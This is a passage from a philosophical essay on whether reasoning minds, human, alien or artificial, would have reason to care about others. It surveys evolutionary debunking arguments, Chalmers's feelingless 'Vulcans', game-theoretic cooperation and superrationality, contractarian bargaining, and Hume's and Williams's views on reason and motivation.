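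Sidgwick's axiom does not refer to human nature, so it would apply to the non-human reasoner. But it doesn't specify what is good or bad, so the argument from suffering also needs the claim that suffering is bad. A mind could accept either the axiom or this claim without the other. Sidgwick also thought it rational to pursue one's own happiness, and he never found a way to reconcile this with pursuing the good of everyone.

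Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think they can settle the conflict in favour of impartiality. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), they say we can rely on a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if we can't plausibly explain it as a product of evolution or some other process unconnected with truth. They think Sidgwick's axiom meets the third condition and egoism does not. They are replying to an argument that no moral belief meets it.

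### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value. Realists hold that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and judgements. The argument from suffering needs something like realism if it is to give a reason to help to a mind that has no attitude in favour of helping.

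Street begins with how natural selection influenced what humans value. In most societies, people think that they should stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. The opposite values are conceivable, but an animal that treated danger as a reason to go ahead would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also protect their young and help those who have helped them. Street thinks that selection shaped simpler tendencies, not moral beliefs directly, and that these tendencies then influenced the judgements people reached through culture and reflection. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only when it was useful to the colony.

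A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, people who trust their values are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry them, and who would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we can test one value judgement only by relying on others, which selection has also influenced.

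The realist may instead say that our ancestors survived because they could tell what was really valuable. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation because it adds an unnecessary assumption. Parents who value their children feed and protect them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not the children have any value independent of what people think.

Street rejects realism but does not conclude that nothing matters. She holds that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On one version of this view, I have a reason to do something if I would still judge that I had one after making all my value judgements fit together. The man's pain would then give him a reason to seek relief, and it would presumably give the woman who stops a reason to help him. But if the reasoner had no attitude that favoured helping, and reflection would not produce one, it would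 have no reason to help.

### Whether pain is an exception

Many realists think pain is the best case for their view, because it seems bad whatever anyone believes about it. In reply, Street considers only whether pain is bad for the person who has it. She thinks that if realists can't defend even that claim, they have no hope of showing that pain gives other people reasons.

After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a new drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. If pain is just the sensation, he is still in pain, but it is hard to see what reason he has to stop a feeling he likes. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person dislikes it, pain may well be bad, but its badness depends partly on the person's attitude.

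Skarsaune answers that realists such as Nagel and Parfit never denied this. They think the badness of pain depends on the dislike that makes it pain, but not on anyone's beliefs or judgements about it. This is a good reply, because even if the man's suffering depends on his own reaction to a sensation, it doesn't follow that its badness depends on what the reasoner thinks of it.

Skarsaune also thinks that realists can explain how evolved beliefs about value could often be true. Selection made people enjoy food, company and their children's welfare, and they came to value these things because they enjoyed them. If pleasure is good for whoever has it, selection both made these things good for people and led people to value them, so our ancestors needed no special ability to detect value. But the explanation assumes only that pleasure is good, and pain bad, for the person who feels it, so an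 egoist can accept all of it.

### What selection would have favoured

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that selection explains many moral beliefs, including the belief that we should favour ourselves and our families, but they deny that it explains Sidgwick's axiom. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016) says that we should expect evolved creatures to care about themselves, their kin, those who might return a favour, and members of their own small group, which for most of human evolution seldom had more than 200 people. We should not expect them to care about outsiders who can do nothing for them, because making sacrifices for such people usually lowers fitness. If careful thinkers still find the axiom self-evident, they have probably reached it by reasoning. Selection favoured reasoning because it was useful in other ways, but people can also use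 it to discover things that don't help them pass on their genes, as when counting led to square roots.

Street had considered a similar suggestion. An ability to predict ordinary physical events could plausibly develop into astrophysics, since both are about the physical world. It is harder to say what simpler ability could have developed into a grasp of independent truths about value, unless it was already an ability to detect them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that it was the ability to notice arbitrary distinctions. But someone who cares about nobody also avoids arbitrary distinctions, and the axiom requires more than avoiding them.

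Roger Crisp, another philosopher who has written on Sidgwick, objected that selection would not have produced egoism either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, because on average a brother shares half of one's genes and a first cousin an eighth. A strict egoist would not make that sacrifice unless he cared about them. So if a principle is more credible because selection would not have favoured it, egoism becomes more credible too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not exactly what selection would favour, but reply that looking after oneself usually increases fitness, while impartial help for strangers usually reduces it.

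This explains why people value their own good, but Sidgwick's axiom also gives them a reason to promote that good. Egoism differs in claiming that nobody else's good counts, and an ancestor who lived by that claim would probably have done badly in a small community. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive". Crisp (2025), whose article borrows the title of their 2012 paper, contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoism, but argues for a more sceptical approach to such disputes.

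### Kahane's criticism

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants for the sake of argument that selection explains partiality but not the axiom that everyone's good matters equally. He argues that the axiom gives no guidance until we know what is good or bad for people, and that selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality. As Street says, an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. By de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own standard, then, we can't rely on the belief that pain is bad, and we would know that everyone's good matters equally without knowing what that good is.

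De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution explains every theory of what is good for people, none is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to a dispute among cult members about what makes their leader great. If they learn that someone brainwashed them into thinking he is great, they should doubt that he is great at all, not resume their dispute. Kahane also thinks that some theories are less exposed to this kind of doubt than others. Selection does not readily explain the belief that the best life is ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. An impartial mind that accepted such a theory might help everyone contemplate but see no reason to relieve the man's pain.

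Defenders of the axiom could answer the evolutionary argument by saying that the badness of pain still seems evident after careful reflection. But many parents would say the same about their special duty to put their own children first, and if this answer protects the first belief, it also protects the second. Kahane concludes that evolution discredits either both beliefs or neither.

An appeal to introspection is different, because a parent can't find out by introspection that her child matters more than others. If Rawlette is right, people feel the badness of pain and don't have to rely on an evolved belief about it. Kahane doubts this, because someone can know exactly what his pain is like without perceiving an objective truth about value, and selection would have disposed him to believe that pain is bad whether or not he perceived one. Still, it is hard to accept that a man in agony could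 be wrong to think it is bad for him, and introspection seems to be good evidence that it is. But introspection does not show that his agony gives a stranger a reason to help, so the argument still needs Sidgwick's axiom.

Evolutionary arguments of this kind can remove our justification for believing the axiom, but they can't show that it is false. The careful thinkers who agree about it all share an evolutionary past, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. A mind with a quite different origin would provide better evidence if it reached the axiom by itself. If such a mind considered the axiom carefully and saw no reason to accept it, that would be evidence against it.

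### Minds that think but feel nothing

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines conscious beings that perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the *Star Trek* characters, who do have emotions but have learned to control them. No known human lacks all these feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has many pleasant experiences.

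Suppose we tell a Vulcan that suffering is bad. If people get their idea of badness from feeling it, as Rawlette thinks, the Vulcan will understand us only in part, like someone blind from birth who hears that scarlet is a vivid colour. It could learn which experiences people call bad and predict what they will do to avoid them. On Nagel's view, it could also form a concept of an experience that it can't imagine. It might find Sidgwick's axiom easier to grasp, since we don't need to feel anything to see that a good is no greater because it is ours.

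The Vulcan would have to take other people's word that suffering is bad. This can be reasonable, as when a colour-blind electrician asks a colleague which wire is red. But a Vulcan that had read Kahane could object that humans would believe pain was bad whether or not it was. A human can reply that he knows from his own experience that pain is bad, but the Vulcan has no such experience to draw on.

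Whether the Vulcan would help is a separate question. Kant said, in lectures on metaphysics that Chalmers cites, that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects without being moved by them. Chalmers disagrees, and thinks a Vulcan could aim to advance science or help those around it because it judged these things important. Neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems involved in wanting something from those involved in liking it, and argue that each can operate without the other. People also do many things that give them no pleasure. This evidence makes Kant's claim doubtful, but it comes from creatures that can feel pleasure, so it doesn't prove that a mind could want things if it had never liked anything.

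If Chalmers is right, a mind can care about others without having any feelings of its own. A Vulcan, which has no feelings, would stop for the man on the bench if it thought helping people was important, but might walk past if it thought only astronomy was. Having feelings doesn't guarantee that a mind will care, either, since a sadist knows what pain is like and wants his victim to have more of it.

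### Deserving concern and giving it

Nearly every human, including newborns, has valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. Chalmers thinks these are among the most primitive forms of consciousness, so any conscious animal probably has them. He is less confident about artificial minds, which might be able to perceive and think consciously before they can feel pleasure or pain. Even if all conscious animals have valenced experiences, we have no good reason to expect them in every possible mind.

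Concern for others does not follow from valence alone. A mind that suffers has a reason to end its own suffering, but it needs Sidgwick's axiom, or something like it, to conclude that it has a reason to end anyone else's. Its own pain will usually move it to act, but someone distressed by another person's pain can often end the distress by leaving, as some students in the Elaine experiment did. A mind that judged the other person's pain to be bad in itself might stay and help, though it is uncertain whether every mind that made this judgement would be moved by it.

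The argument works much better as an account of who deserves concern, because what matters is whether the one who needs help has experiences that feel good or bad. The man's pain explains what is at stake for him, and why a broken leg matters in a way that a broken chair does not. It would explain this equally well if he were an infant or a dog, neither of which can act on reasons it has reflected on. The explanation doesn't depend on whether the passer-by can suffer, so it also implies little about what the passer-by will want to do.

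Valence may not settle even who deserves concern. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human. He asks us to consider people with very faint feelings. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if they stopped mattering when the last trace of feeling disappeared. If they matter less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, which he finds unacceptable. This argument is not conclusive, because the small difference between faint feeling and none can matter, as it does between a faint pulse and none.

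*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, a 2020 blog post, leans towards the view that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself, but holds that we would still have strong moral reasons to give it the capacity to feel. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. A Vulcan on the bench with a broken leg would feel no pain, but if it had a train to catch, the woman could have a reason to help it to the platform.

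## Arguments from social life and cooperation

The Vulcan on the bench might need a stranger's help to reach its train, and the stranger might one day need the Vulcan's help. Most minds we know of depend on others, as even Kant's prosperous man might, and perhaps this gives minds a reason to care about one another. Biologists have asked what kind of conscience evolves in social animals. Game theorists have asked when a mind with purely selfish goals should cooperate, and their answers also apply to minds that never evolved.

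### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably gain a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's.

1. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy its companions' company, sympathise with them to some extent and help them.
2. An intelligent animal remembers what it has done. Hunger soon passes and leaves only a faint memory, while the social instinct is always present. If the animal has neglected a companion in order to eat, it looks back with dissatisfaction and feels that it ought to have acted differently.
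3. Once the animals have language, they can tell one another how each of them should act for the good of the group.
4. Habit makes them readier to comply.

Darwin thought the conscience of such an animal could differ from ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought the bees would still have a sense of right and wrong, and a worker who spared her brother might feel guilty about it.

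Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had limited their own numbers by killing infant girls. If the bee can only compare one instinct with another, Darwin seems to be right. She might look for a milder solution if she saw that her brother's life mattered as much as her own, but her social instincts do not supply this thought, which is close to Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence.

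Social feeling can also be narrow. Darwin says that animals' sympathy extends only to their own community. He describes an old baboon that came back down a hillside, past a pack of dogs, to rescue a young one, but he also says that animals will drive a wounded companion out of the herd or gore it to death. An instinct this narrow would not lead anyone to help a stranger.

### Ruse and Wilson on other species

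In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) conclude that ethics is particular to a species. They argue that genes bias how human minds develop, so that people find some rules easier to accept than others. Their main example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together before the age of about six seldom form strong sexual bonds with each other later. Researchers found this even among unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim. Inbreeding makes children more likely to be ill or die, so natural selection favoured this inhibition. Many societies then turned it into a taboo without knowing about genetics.

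Ruse and Wilson think that selection shaped the rest of the moral sense in similar ways, including the tendencies to help relatives and return favours. They think selection gave people a false belief in an objective morality that binds everyone, because people cooperate better if they hold it. In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Ruse (2009) still argued that ethics is an illusion that makes us good cooperators.

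An intelligent species with a different history would have different biases. Ruse and Wilson suggest that such a species might sincerely approve of cannibalism, killing one's parents, or the love of darkness and decay. E. O. Wilson had already used an imaginary society of termites to make this point in his 1979 lecture *Comparative Social Theory*, where he argued that human morality occupies only a tiny part of the space of possible moralities.

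These examples make it doubtful that every social species would accept human rules, but they don't describe a species without concern for others. Some human societies have eaten their dead as a mark of respect, and a species that killed its parents might do so because old parents wanted to die. Even if two species disagree, at least one of them may be mistaken. Ruse and Wilson reply, much as Street does, that we would have the same moral beliefs even if there were no moral truths, but Skarsaune's answer to Street applies to them too.

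In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, Richards (2019) agrees that human morality evolved but argues that a radically different moral system is impossible. In the 1980s he suggested that acting morally means acting for the good of the community. By that definition, Darwin's bees act morally when they kill their brothers for the good of the hive. But the definition doesn't require them to care about their brothers or about anyone outside the hive.

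### The Golden Rule and relativity

People who search for alien signals often assume that a distant civilisation would send messages for our benefit. The collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism* examines this assumption. In the chapter *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, Rolston (2014) suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

Rolston points out that science is also the work of evolved brains and particular cultures, yet nobody thinks the periodic table is true only for humans. So the fact that our moral sense evolved doesn't show that its principles apply only to us. He accepts that some rules are local, since only a species with sexes needs a sexual ethic. But the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us doesn't refer to anything peculiar to Earth. If visitors from space enslaved humans to build a space station, Rolston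 thinks we would rightly condemn them.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a moral principle merely because the people who hold it evolved, but it does not show that the Golden Rule resembles relativity. We can expect alien physicists to agree with ours because mistakes in physics have practical consequences. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, and if engineers ignored this, the positions they calculated would soon be wrong by kilometres. Alien engineers with similar satellites would find the same error. It is harder to say what would go wrong for aliens who rejected the Golden Rule. Their society might collapse, but societies that treated their members tolerably and their slaves cruelly have lasted for centuries. If a society did collapse, this would show that the rule is useful but not that it is true.

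Rolston also mentions that versions of the rule appear in many religions, whose followers spread it far beyond their own tribes. But all those religions began with humans, so their agreement is weak evidence about non-human minds.

The Golden Rule's requirements also depend on what its followers want. A worker bee might sincerely think that if she were a drone the hive no longer needed, her sisters should kill her. She could then kill such a drone without breaking the rule. Two species could therefore both accept the rule and still be appalled by each other's conduct.

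### Whether technology requires cooperation

Any civilisation that sends signals must have technology. Dunér argues in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity* that technology cannot develop without intersubjectivity, the ability to share experiences of objects and events. Dunér also argues that advanced technology needs a lasting and complex society with some regulated system of collaboration, such as ethics. Its members must be able to discuss abstract ideas and divide the thinking among themselves.

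This is plausible for a species that has to invent everything for itself. Thousands of people contribute to a radio telescope, and most of them never meet. But collaboration can rest on fear. The first rocket to reach space was a German V-2, and concentration-camp prisoners assembled many V-2s in an underground factory. The engineers had to cooperate closely with one another but did not have to care about the prisoners.

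Kelly Smith's related suggestion in *Manifest Complexity* is that if sociality, reason and culture are linked strongly enough, any non-human being that could reflect on such things would share the moral outlook he bases on them. We can look for this link in only one species, so we cannot tell how strong it is.

A mind might also become capable without having had companions. In *Caring Capacity and Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella (2014) describes how altruism could spread beyond kin as caring requires less sacrifice, but acknowledges that his model barely applies to a single being with no history of social evolution. An artificial mind could acquire its builders' technology without going through the long period of cooperation that produced it.

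Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that evolution would push artificial minds towards cooperation too. When a forager finds more food than she can use, the surplus is worth little to her, but it could keep alive an unlucky neighbour who may later save her in return. Hadza hunters of large game succeeded on average only once in 37 hunting days in the wet season, so those who shared benefited greatly. Vallstrom expects that wealth will make minds more generous, because they lose less by giving. Some of the evidence he cites points the other way, since people in dictator games give away a smaller share when there is more money to divide.

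His argument covers only artificial minds that meet the conditions for evolution. They would have to vary, and those that cooperated would have to survive or multiply more than those that did not. A single mind with no rivals and ample supplies would be under no evolutionary pressure to cooperate.

### Meeting the same partner again

A mind can come to cooperate through evolution or by working out that cooperating is in its interests. Game theorists study the second route with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

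| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | I get 3, the other gets 3 | I get 0, the other gets 5 |
| I defect | I get 5, the other gets 0 | I get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, I get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, I get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So I do better by defecting in either case, and so does the other player. If we each care only about our own score, we both defect and get 1, although we could both have had 3 by cooperating.

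Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* that we will play again, and that the other player will cooperate until I defect and then never cooperate again. If I always cooperate, I can expect

*3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)*

If I defect now, I get 5 in this round and at most 1 in every later round, so I can expect

*5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)*

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *w* is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 or higher. If *w* is 0.9, I can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. If it is 0.2, I can expect 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from defecting.

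This argument has an advantage over arguments from suffering or agency, because it relies only on what the mind already wants. A mind that understood it and still defected would be failing by its own standards.

Under permanent retaliation, though, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. "Tit for tat", which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 with these payoffs. But it sustains cooperation only if *w* is at least 2/3, because at lower values a player could do better against it by alternately defecting and cooperating. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both players expect the other always to defect, neither gains by being the first to cooperate. And if they know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round,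 so they have nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The woman in the station will probably never see the man again, so for her *w* is close to zero. She might still help him in order to impress the other passengers. Similarly, cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, are less likely to cheat by biting a customer when other customers are watching. But if no one else is on the platform, a selfish mind has no such reason to stop and help.

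Reciprocity is even harder between civilisations in different star systems. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, discuss why a civilisation would spend resources on a message that might take millennia to arrive and that nobody may hear or answer.

### Cooperating with minds one never meets

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate even if they will play only once. If the problem has a rational answer, two perfectly rational players will both find it and make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

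He wrote to 20 acquaintances and asked each to make a single choice, which would be played against all 19 others, with the payoffs above in dollars. Only six cooperated. Each of them won $15, while each of the 14 defectors won $43. If everyone had cooperated, each would have won $57.

Real players do not reason identically, but their reasoning may be similar. Evidential decision theory recommends the act I would be happiest to learn I was going to perform, given everything that act would indicate. Let *p* be the chance that the other player chooses as I do, whichever choice I make. If I cooperate, I can expect 3*p*, and if I defect, I can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better if *p* is more than 5/7, or about 0.71. Two copies of one program would easily pass this threshold, but Hofstadter's acquaintances would not, since two of them picked at random had only about a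 56 per cent chance of having made the same choice.

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, built an account of ethics on similar reasoning in *Good and Real* (2006). In one of his examples, there are two transparent boxes, and the small one contains a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the large one only if it expected you, on seeing the money, to take the large box alone. You can see that both boxes are full. Drescher thinks you should leave the thousand, even though taking it wouldn't make the million disappear, because people disposed to leave it are the ones who find the large box full. He concludes that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it doesn't cause. When I can easily help somebody, my choice may be connected in a similar way with whether others help me when they could. I would then have a reason to help even a person who can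 never repay me.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory and AI, extended the argument in 2017 to minds too far apart ever to interact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many minds that make decisions much as I do but have different goals. If I give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they will give some weight to mine. Oesterheld argues that with enough such minds, the expected gain can outweigh what I give up, even if my choice is only slight evidence about each of theirs. However, distant minds that share my goals would probably make the same concessions, and I have to count these as losses too.

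Oesterheld gives perhaps the best argument for expecting the reasoner in the station to help. Suppose the reasoner cares only about proving theorems. Somewhere there may be minds that think as it does but care about suffering. If it helps the man, it has reason to expect that some of them will prove theorems, although it will never hear of them.

### The causal decision theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist judges an act only by what it would cause. The other player's choice does not depend causally on mine, so they have the same chance *q* of cooperating whatever I do. My expected payoff is 3*q* if I cooperate and 1 + 4*q* if I defect, so defecting is better by 1 + *q*, however alike we are. On this view, it is a mistake to cooperate because doing so would be good news about the other player, just as it is a mistake to hold up a barometer's needle to prevent a storm.

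The comparison is weaker when the other player is an exact copy of me. Pushing the needle breaks its usual connection with the weather, but thinking the problem through doesn't break my connection with a copy that is thinking it through in the same way. Two evidential reasoners who know they are copies will get 3 each, and two causal reasoners will get 1 each. The causal reasoners can reply that each of them would have done worse by cooperating, given what the other was going to do, and that the game rewards irrationality. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for more than 50 years without agreeing.

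Showing that evidential reasoning is correct would not be enough to support a conclusion about all minds. A mind that reasoned causally could still form accurate beliefs and choose effective means to its ends, but the argument would give it no reason to cooperate. Its behaviour would also be poor evidence of what evidential reasoners will do, so they would have less reason to cooperate with it.

### Cooperation without concern

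On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units fired at such predictable times and places that few people got hurt. Each side held back because the other did, though both were still trying to win the war. The arguments from repeated play and from similar reasoning both support restraint of this purely instrumental kind.

A mind that cared about the other player would not need either argument to cooperate. Suppose it gives the other's score as much weight as its own. It then values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2 and either mixed outcome at 5, so it prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, even if they will play only once and have nothing in common. A mind that cooperates only when it expects to meet the other player again therefore probably cares about that player little or not at all.

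Dependence could still produce concern indirectly. Ruse and Wilson say that people do better in society by following its moral code than by calculating their own advantage from moment to moment, and they describe moral feeling as a shortcut. On their account, humans came to help because it seemed right, and the feeling is real even though it evolved because it was advantageous. But a mind that could calculate its advantage quickly and with little effort would have less need for this shortcut.

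Partner choice may also favour real concern for others. A selfish partner will leave for a better offer, so if minds can read one another's motives, they should prefer partners who care about them. A mind that wanted good partners might then have a reason to become caring, much as someone might take up running to get fit and come to love it. This reason is weaker for a mind that can fake concern, and it supports concern only for potential partners.

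### Those with nothing to trade

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considered creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. He thought justice existed because it was useful to those who practised it, and these creatures couldn't make it useful to us. Their only protection would be our compassion, and a non-human mind might lack compassion.

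David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, developed a moral theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that rational people who care only about their own aims would agree to limit how they pursue them, because everyone would gain. He also argued that they would keep the agreement with others who were disposed to keep it, as long as people could tell well enough who was trustworthy.

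Suppose that one mind could get 10 by itself and another could get 2, but that together they could get 16, which is 4 more than their separate total. If they split the extra 4 equally, they end up with 12 and 4. Each gains 2, though the weaker mind still has less. If the weaker mind could add nothing to what the stronger produces alone, there would be no surplus to share and the stronger would have no reason to make an agreement. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality that depends on mutual benefit. The agreement does not protect them, even if people love them.

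Dependence gives a mind a reason to help only those it depends on. This would leave out newborns, dogs and Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha, among others, although most people would count them among those who most need protection. The man on the bench may be left out too, at least from the reasoner's point of view, since the reasoner needs nothing he could give.

Superrational cooperation does a little better. Oesterheld's argument covers only minds whose decisions resemble one's own, so it gives no direct weight to a baby or a dog. It can protect them only indirectly, if enough of the other minds it covers care about them.

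A strong mind could also reason that an even stronger one might exist. If it helps the weak, this may be evidence that the stronger mind will help it. Suppose it would lose 2 units of value by helping the weak and gain 7 if the stronger mind helped it. Helping is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving that help by more than 2/7. A mind that was sure it was the strongest, or that stronger minds reasoned quite differently, would not have this reason to help.

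### Bargaining under ideal conditions

The bargainers in Gauthier's theory may know too much about themselves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society. They would have a selfish reason to want the helpless protected, because they might turn out to be helpless themselves.

The reasoner might have to agree to a rule about helping before it knows whether it will be the helper or the man on the bench. If the man would gain 7 from help and the helper would lose 2, a reasoner with an equal chance of being either can expect a net gain of 2.5 (3.5 − 1) from a rule that requires help. It would accept the rule even if it had no sympathy and the man had nothing to offer in return.

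In a recent commentary, *Altruism and normative bargaining*, Thorstad applies a related idea to psychology. He responds to a theory that explains moral behaviour through bargaining by people with limited time and mental resources. He suggests that, to explain altruism, the theory may need to emphasise bargaining under normative conditions more than bargaining under actual conditions. This could explain why people help those with nothing to offer, since they may ask what a helpless person could reasonably demand if able to bargain, and act on the answer. But the theory would need to specify what the normative conditions are, and Thorstad says the idea raises important questions for future research.

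This is promising as an explanation of human behaviour. It is less persuasive as a reason for all minds to help, because the reasoner in the station is not behind a veil and knows that it is not the one on the bench. It can agree that it would have accepted the rule behind one, and ask why that should matter now. We could answer that it is unfair to exploit a position it did nothing to earn. That is a good answer to someone who cares about fairness, but Ruse and Wilson suspect that the emphasis on fairness in theories like Rawls's results from a history of exchanging favours. If so, a mind with another history might see nothing wrong in using what it knows.

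Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the imaginary bargain. Rawls's bargainers represent people who can cooperate as members of a society, and he thought that our duties to animals lay outside his theory. We could let the reasoner suppose that it might turn out to be a dog or a newborn baby, and it would then want rules that protect them. But we would include them because we already think that what happens to them matters. Darwin's worker bee might want the milder solution that Sidgwick expected of her if she supposed that she might turn out to be a drone, but her dependence on the hive gives her no reason to suppose this.

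## Possible minds that reason well and do not care

Arguments from causal reasoning, prudence, agency, suffering and dependence all face the objection that a mind could have the attribute, reason without error, and still care about nobody else. Darwin's worker bee, for example, could understand exactly what her brother stands to lose and still kill him. Real people provide only doubtful examples, since people with psychopathy often reason badly about their own lives too. Philosophers have therefore asked whether such a mind is possible, and what would follow if it were.

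### Hume on reason and preference

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning discovers relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or between causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't concern us if we are indifferent to both. Reason can therefore show us how to get what we want, but only a passion can oppose another passion.

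Hume's second argument is about truth. A belief can be false because it represents something. Anger, he thinks, doesn't represent anything, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall doesn't, so it can't conflict with reason. A passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when she learns that it isn't. But the reasoner in the station has no false beliefs about the man's pain, so no discovery of this kind has to change what it wants.

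Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He also says, in a less often quoted remark, that it is equally consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. So he isn't recommending selfishness. On his view, a person who gives up everything for the man on the bench and a mind that walks past him are equally free from error. He also thinks people can knowingly prefer their own lesser good without being unreasonable, so prudence is no more rational than altruism.

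He can also explain why altruism often seems like a conclusion of reason. He counts benevolence and kindness to children among the desires so calm that we know them mainly by their effects. Because these desires feel much like quiet thinking, people mistake them for it. The woman in the station may believe she simply saw what to do, when in fact an instinct moved her.

Hume assumes that reason can assess only whether something represents the world correctly. Korsgaard objected in 1997 that reason then can't even require people to take the means to their ends. Suppose a man wants to save his tooth, knows that only a filling will save it, and never gets round to seeing the dentist. He has no false belief, yet he seems irrational. If he is, reason has at least one rule that isn't about truth, and it might have others. But this rule only requires him to act on an end he already has, so it doesn't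 show that reason could give a mind an end it lacks.

### Williams on what an agent could come to want

Bernard Williams defended a broader version of Hume's view in *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to want to do it by reasoning soundly from the motives she already has. These motives need not be selfish, and they include loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of judgement.

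False beliefs don't create reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Sound reasoning can do much more than find means to ends. A person can decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or imagine an outcome so clearly that she starts or stops wanting it. Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. So the reasoner in the station could have a reason to help without knowing it, if imagining the man's pain would engage some motive it already has. If no sound reasoning from its existing motives could lead it to help, it has no reason to help.

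Many people would say that it has a reason anyway. Williams discusses an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family know this and still make the claim, so they must mean that the reason holds whatever his motives are. Williams calls this an external reason, and argues against it roughly as follows.

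1. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason.
2. The bare truth of the claim couldn't explain his enlisting, because it is supposed to be true even while he has no motive to enlist. He would have to come to believe it.
3. Believing it would give him a new motive. It isn't enough for his family's speeches to sweep him along. He has to reach the belief by deliberating correctly.
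4. But he has no motive from which he could deliberate his way to this new one. If he had, his reason would have been internal all along.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, are incoherent, or misleadingly express something else. He thinks we can tell an egoist that he is cruel or inconsiderate, or that things would be better if he helped, but that calling him irrational is "bluff". He writes that the egoist's trouble "is not characteristically irrationality".

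John McDowell replied in 1995 that the third step is too strict. A person can come to see something correctly through upbringing, or through something like conversion, without reasoning her way there from earlier motives. Someone who learns to appreciate difficult music may discover what was good in it all along. The reasoner may likewise be missing a reason that it cannot reach by argument. That is possible, but McDowell's reply gives no way to distinguish a mind that has learned to see a reason from one that has merely changed.

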